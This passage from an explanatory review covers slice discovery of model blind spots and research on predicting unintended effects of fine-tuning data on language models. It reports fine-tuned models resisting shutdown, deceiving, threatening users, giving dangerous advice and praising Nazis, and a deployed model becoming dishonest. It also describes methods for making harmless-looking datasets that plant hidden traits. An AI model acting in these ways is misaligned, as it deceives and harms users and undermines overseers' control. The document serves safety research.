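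*CB-SLICE* (2026) instead explains errors using a model that first predicts human-readable concepts and then uses them to predict the label. The explanations are easy to read, but someone has to supply the list of concepts. If "chest drain" isn't on the list, the explanation can't include it. The paper leaves the problem of incomplete or unavailable lists to future work.

Researchers have also begun to apply these ideas to language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) looks for kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, and *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has people assign selected examples to slices.

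A program that can suggest hundreds of explanations will find some that fit by chance. If 41 unrelated properties each have a 5% chance of appearing to predict errors, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴¹, or about 88%. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, address this with a method called JANUS. For each property, it calculates

difference = error rate with the property − error rate without it

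JANUS then shuffles the properties among the examples to measure how large a difference arises by chance. It reports a property that stands out only if the difference on examples set aside for checking has the same direction and is at least ten points.

The team first tried JANUS on 160 questions about linked tables, designed so that questions requiring more lookups would be harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 65% of the questions with long chains of lookups, compared with 7.5% of the others, and JANUS confirmed the pattern. On samples from two public benchmarks, a search program called SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but JANUS confirmed none of the properties the team had chosen to test.

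The model may still have had blind spots on the benchmarks, because the samples contained only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations with samples of those sizes, JANUS confirmed a real ten-point difference less than 4% of the time, and it needed a difference of roughly 36 to 47 points to succeed in 80% of trials. The invented company's detector missed 1% of people at crossings and 60% elsewhere, a 59-point difference that is well above that range. Many real blind spots fall below it, so a team that wants to confirm a moderate difference needs far more test data than these samples provided.

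### Failures that the collected data can't show

Every slice these methods report is a subset of images or texts that someone collected. If the invented company's cars never saved images in snow, no clustering method can produce a slice of pedestrians in snow. Very rare conditions cause almost the same problem. If one pedestrian in 10,000 uses a wheelchair, a test set of 10,000 pedestrians has about a 37% chance of containing no wheelchair users and a 0.4% chance of containing five or more.

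The methods also count errors by comparing predictions with labels, so they can miss a failure when the label is misleading. They would probably have missed the asthma rule in the pneumonia project and the racial disparity in the health-cost program.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino could give developers a false sense of security. They recommend using it alongside ordinary tests on representative, accurately labelled data.

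People can help find such blind spots because they know things that aren't in the dataset. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a visual tool for examining a classifier's mistakes. A user might notice that many of the cats the classifier mistook for dogs were on grass, mark the grass in a few pictures, and have the tool measure how strongly grass is associated with dogs. The paper also considers missing associations. Someone who knows that cats can be black may realise that a training set has no black cats, even though no image in the set could show this.

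A person can then find a black cat. Ahn and colleagues cite several studies in which crowdworkers identified inputs that caused problems for a model. ObjectNet's workers did something similar when they photographed chairs lying on their sides, although a program chose the poses. The invented company could send employees with cameras to cross roads in places where its test cars never slowed. Different testers will try different things, so the disagreement Johnson and colleagues observed could be an advantage here.

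Human testing is slow, however, and staging scenes on a busy road at night can be dangerous. Generated inputs are cheaper and easier to control. The researchers who stress-tested OpenAI's model spec used language models to write far more requests than a team of people could in a reasonable time. An image generator or a driving simulator could put the same pedestrian in sunshine, rain and snow, so engineers can see whether the weather alone changes the result.

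An image generator also inherits assumptions from its training data. If it learned from photographs that people chose to share online, the chairs it generates will probably be upright unless someone asks for something else. The SMIRK team's simulator was similarly limited to the objects the team had added. Generated images may also fail to show what the engineer requested, or contain flaws that confuse the detector but would never occur on a road.

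These approaches can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The invented company could have a language model list situations in which pedestrians might be hard to detect, then search its images for each one, much as GH-ESD does. A situation with no matching images would be a gap in the data, whatever the detector's score. The engineers could generate pictures of that situation to see quickly how the detector performs, then photograph a smaller number of real people to check the result. If the detector missed people in generated snow but found them in real snow, the problem would probably be the generated pictures.

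## Can developers predict what a training set will teach a language model?

Developers need a trained model to look for failing slices. Developers of language models would rather get a warning before training, because training is expensive and nobody can test for every behaviour afterwards. They can predict some behaviours by reading the examples, since a model trained on examples that contain threats will probably make threats. But a model can also acquire a *training side effect*, a behaviour that the developer did not intend and that the examples do not openly show.

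Two findings from 2025 drew attention to this problem. Both involve fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming requests and answers. Every answer contained insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this *emergent misalignment*.

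The team also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to give a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a class. Neither made models broadly misaligned. Since the second control's answers were identical to the original ones, the insecure code alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that insecure code implies a malicious author when nobody asked for it, but not when it was requested for a class.

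On that account, the examples fit both "write insecure code" and "act against the user", much as CoinRun's training levels fit both "fetch the coin" and "run to the right". *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites research suggesting that the broader change, acting against the user, is easier for a model to learn.

The finding contradicts the assumption that a narrow dataset has narrow effects. The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original study found a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that its team selected after seeing the results, but 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how the model answers questions in general.

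Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and found the effect again, with deception rising by 23 percentage points. They then trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each. Only two became significantly more misaligned from the insecure code both times, and three more did so once. The two that did so both times were the only models of the 12 with both chat training and more than 200 billion parameters.

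They also saved copies of the models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became statistically detectable. Stopping early might therefore avoid most of the misalignment. But when they used adversarial prompts, an early copy of one of the two consistent models behaved much like the fully trained one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) interprets this to mean that the behaviour was suppressed in that model rather than removed.

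Dubiński and colleagues found a similar problem with two other apparent remedies, stating a harmless purpose and mixing in ordinary data. They asked each fine-tuned model the usual test questions, then repeated the questions in a form that resembled the training data. For example, they asked models trained on the mixed data to format their answers as Python code.

| Training data | Model | Misaligned answers, usual form | Misaligned answers, form like the training data |
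|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | Near zero |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4.1 | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary conversation | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |

Stating the purpose therefore worked in GPT-4o but only partly in GPT-4.1. The results from mixed data are more worrying, because developers nearly always mix their data. A team that tested the last two models with the usual questions would have had little reason to suspect the code.

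A single misalignment rate also doesn't show what kind of misalignment a model has. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in these behaviours, so a developer who knew only that a dataset was forecast to cause "misalignment" would not know what to test for.

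### A trait in data that never mention it

A security expert who read the examples in the insecure-code experiment would have noticed the flaws, but in *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the training data may contain nothing an expert could notice. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes a typical experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait with an instruction such as "My favorite color is emerald", then have it generate sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers without showing it the instruction. The student becomes more likely to answer "emerald" when asked for its favourite colour.

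In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built datasets with hidden preferences and had people and language models remove anything that seemed related to those preferences. Before training, the language model Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader in 9.4% of answers. After training on 8,747 examples with a hidden preference for Reagan, it named him in 98.4%. Training on a control dataset without the preference made no substantial difference.

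Researchers have passed on misalignment this way as well as preferences, so developers can't assume that data which look harmless teach nothing harmful.

Cloud and colleagues' theory, which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarises, applies to a teacher and student that start out identical. A simplified version shows why the subject of the data may not matter. Let θ stand for the student's adjustable numbers and θ + d for the teacher's, where d is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd, where J records how much each output changes when each number changes. If the student takes a small training step towards the teacher's outputs, with squared error as the measure of distance, its numbers change by

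step = η JᵀJd

where η is the step size. To find how far this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by d:

d · step = η |Jd|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input was about. This argument doesn't apply if the two models started from different values. In the original experiments, traits did not pass between models with independent starting values.

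Later papers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the effect requires teacher and student to share starting values. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) links the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added numbers, and reports that it disappears when researchers train the whole model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, published a few months later, found the effect without LoRA, and between models that differed in starting values, training text, size or design.

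If the newer results hold up, the effect requires neither a common origin nor LoRA. It could still be fragile. According to the LoRA paper, it can vanish when the instructions at the start of a conversation differ from those in training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that the trait depends mostly on a few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written something different. A developer who doesn't know the trait has no obvious way to find those positions by reading.

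### Projecting the data onto a known trait

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Activations can reflect patterns that a reader would miss. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* to measure one trait at a time.

To build the vector for flattery, for example, developers have the model answer the same questions in a flattering way and in a frank way. They average the activations for each kind of answer and subtract:

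v = average activation (flattering) − average activation (frank)

They do this at every layer and keep the vector that changes the model's behaviour most when they add it to the activations. To screen a dataset, they run its answers through the model before any training, and do the same with the answers the model would have given to the same prompts. The dataset's score is the average difference along v:

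score = average of [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)] · v / |v|

A high score means training may make the model more flattering. The subtraction matters because a model that already gives compliments will learn little from a dataset full of them. Developers can also score each example separately to find and read the ones responsible for a high score.

This requires no training, but developers have to generate an answer to every prompt and build a vector for every trait they want to check. So they must name each trait in advance, just as some methods for explaining a classifier's errors need a list of concepts. Few developers would have built a vector for the trait that appeared in another experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which fine-tuning a model on outdated bird names made it answer as if it lived in the nineteenth century.

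### Data2Behavior

Wang and colleagues call the task of predicting unintended behaviour before training *Data2Behavior*. Their own method needs a question to ask the model but no vector for the trait. They run every training example through the untrained model, take the activations hᵢ at the end of each one, and average them over the n examples:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then ask the model a test question, such as who its favourite leader is, and add the average to its activations a at each layer while it answers:

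a′ = a + αh

The method treats training as a push in the direction of the average example, and α sets the strength of that push. The prediction is the share of answers that mention Reagan. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Hidden preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
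| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

Neither a keyword search nor a reading of the examples by GPT-4o found anything in any of the four datasets. The new method predicted the first two results fairly well. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but missed most of the change. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the rate fell sharply.

The control data partly explains the New York failure. Training on it lowered the rate to 0.8%, so the drop came from fine-tuning in general and had little to do with the hidden preference. The way Wang and colleagues chose α may also have ruled out a correct prediction. They tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which was the highest rate in the cases where they show several values. Since α = 0 leaves the model unchanged, picking the highest rate can never predict a drop.

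The team also tested whether the method could predict an increase in unsafe answers. Insecure code raised the rate from 40.8% to 45.4%, compared with a prediction of 44.9%. Secure code raised it to 47.9%, compared with a prediction of 45.1%. The predictions are close, but secure code raised the rate slightly more than insecure code did, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can predict emergent misalignment.

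A prediction took 10% to 27% as much computing time as fine-tuning, depending on the model and dataset. If those times cover only one value of α, trying several would use up much of the saving. The method also requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. Its false alarm rate is hard to estimate because Wang and colleagues ignored changes below a threshold that they set differently for each model and task.

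### From one value to another

Developers often fine-tune a model to be kinder or more honest and want to know what else will change. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, the company's written spec for its Claude models.

They first measured what actually happens. They trained four open models on one value at a time, using two training methods and 49 of the values. They then gave each trained model dilemmas in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the share of dilemmas in which the original model follows some other value, and a′ is the share after training, the effect on that value is

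G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a) / a if it falls

Suppose a model chooses honesty in 60% of the relevant dilemmas. If training on kindness raises that share to 70%, G is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. If it lowers the share to 45%, G is −0.15 / 0.60 = −0.25. Each combination of model and training method gives a 49 × 66 table of these effects.

To predict the table, the researchers represented each value as a list of numbers and calculated how similar each pair of lists was. The more similar two lists are, the more training on one value should strengthen the other. The lists can come from written descriptions of the values, in which case similarity reflects what the values mean to a reader, or from a model's activations when it follows or violates each value, as with persona vectors.

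Written descriptions were almost useless for predicting the measured effects, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best activation-based methods reached 0.45, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks. The highest possible score for a similarity-based method was 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on kindness may affect honesty more than the reverse.

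These predictions could help a developer choose which effects to test first. Liu and colleagues also trained models on 64 random sets of six values. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors stuck to their values better after researchers inserted text that violated those values into the models' responses. But Liu and colleagues had sorted their training data by value beforehand, so to use the method on an existing dataset, a developer would first have to know which value it teaches.

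### Thousands of datasets with known side effects

Testing a prediction method well requires many datasets with unexpected effects, but researchers had only dozens, most of them built by hand or found by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight target behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user, sounding distressed and answering as if in the nineteenth century. Their programs searched for datasets of about 150 questions and answers each that would cause one of these behaviours without appearing to.

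One program repeatedly revised short descriptions of possible datasets and kept the most promising. Another trained a language model to rewrite ordinary examples. Two others used a teacher model that had the trait to rewrite or select ordinary data, as in subliminal learning. The team scored the candidate datasets by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on them and having an inexpensive language model judge its answers.

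A search that runs long enough against one judge will find datasets that score well because of that judge's mistakes. Ye and colleagues therefore had a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, score the answers again. They kept a dataset only if at least three answers showed the behaviour and its rate was above the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the original model's rate. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 passed, and the team published these as a collection called DSSE-1.

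The team measured how natural the datasets looked by having a language model compare them in pairs and pick the one more like real training data. They then converted its choices into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. Many datasets rated as highly as real training data, while the original insecure code usually rated far lower.

To measure how surprising each dataset's effect was, the team had language models read the dataset and predict the effect. In one version, a model listed four possible side effects, and a judge found that none matched the actual effect for 19% of the datasets. In the other, three models each chose from the eight behaviours, and all three were wrong about 20% of the datasets. One dataset that all three got wrong consists of everyday questions with ordinary answers, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

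Ye and colleagues also recruited 25 machine learning researchers and used the answers of the 21 who passed an attention check. Each researcher predicted the effects of eight datasets from a selection of 64. The team later found that many datasets caused several of the behaviours, so it scored the predictions in two ways.

| | Guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the behaviour the dataset was built to cause | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
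| Named any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The second row overstates how well the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol can predict what a dataset will teach. About 67% of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so someone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers without reading anything. Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct answers beyond the 57% were also "resisting shutdown". The first row is therefore a better guide, and it suggests that language models are considerably better than experts at these predictions but still wrong about two times in five.

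Ye and colleagues think fine-tuning on the datasets made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it had previously answered with disclaimers. Since they compared each trained model with the original, a dataset could pass the filter because of an effect that almost any fine-tuning would have. Domingues and colleagues avoided this problem for most of their datasets by training a second model on the same prompts with harmless answers.

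Some datasets may also have passed by chance, because the search tried so many and some effects disappeared when the team retrained the model. But 72% of the datasets also raised the target behaviour in all five other models the team tried, which is hard to explain by chance. The figure was only 53% among datasets whose effects all three language models had failed to predict, so the most surprising effects may be less dependable than the rest.

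### Would these predictions work on ordinary data?

Every dataset in DSSE-1 has a side effect, so a predictor that does well on it has shown only that it can tell which side effect a dataset has. Developers usually need to know first whether a dataset has one at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 ordinary datasets would cause a serious side effect, and that a predictor flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the rest. It would flag 16 datasets correctly and 98 wrongly, so only 14% of its warnings would be right.

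*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasts of whether fine-tuning on a dataset will cause broad misalignment, which is closer to what developers want to know. It concludes that many such failures seem predictable, but that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data.

Ordinary training sets are also mixtures. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* cites the objection that fine-tuning on narrow data alone is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Mixing makes prediction harder for any method that averages. If a share s of the examples carries a hidden trait, Data2Behavior's average becomes

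h = s × h(trait) + (1 − s) × h(rest)

At s = 2%, the trait's contribution is a fiftieth of what it was in the experiments, where every example carried the trait. Developers can partly avoid this dilution by screening each source before combining them. They can't assume that mixing also dilutes the harm, since Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment in models whose training data contained only 5% insecure code.

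Ye and colleagues report that a dataset meant to teach business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and that this was discovered only after the model was in use. This case occurred in ordinary development, so the side effects of ordinary data are a real problem, but one case can't show how common they are or whether they resemble the ones that a search program finds.

### Acting on an uncertain warning

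Deleting a dataset because of a warning that is probably false would be wasteful. But if the warning describes a specific behaviour, the developer can test for it, and a trial run is often affordable. The developer could fine-tune one copy of a model on the suspect data and another on the same prompts with answers known to be harmless, then compare how often each shows the behaviour. Some test questions should resemble the training data, because several of Dubiński and colleagues' models misbehaved only on questions like that.

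Running the trial on a small model saves money. If the small model shows the behaviour, the developer has good reason to worry, since most of the DSSE-1 datasets also affected larger models. If it doesn't, the developer has learned much less. Ye and colleagues kept only datasets that worked on a small model, so their results don't cover data that affect only large ones. Insecure code may be one such dataset, since Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment only in their largest open models.

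If the trial confirms the problem, the developer can look for the examples responsible and rewrite them, or state a harmless purpose in the prompts, then test again. Removing the data is simpler but may also remove useful training. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic left out a training component on business skills that had also covered robustness against adversarial agents. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi notes that the new model was more honest but somewhat worse at resisting prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in the material a model reads), and thinks the missing training is the likely reason. Anthropic knew that the dishonesty was real. If it had only had a forecast, it would have given up some of that resistance to prevent a problem that might never have appeared.
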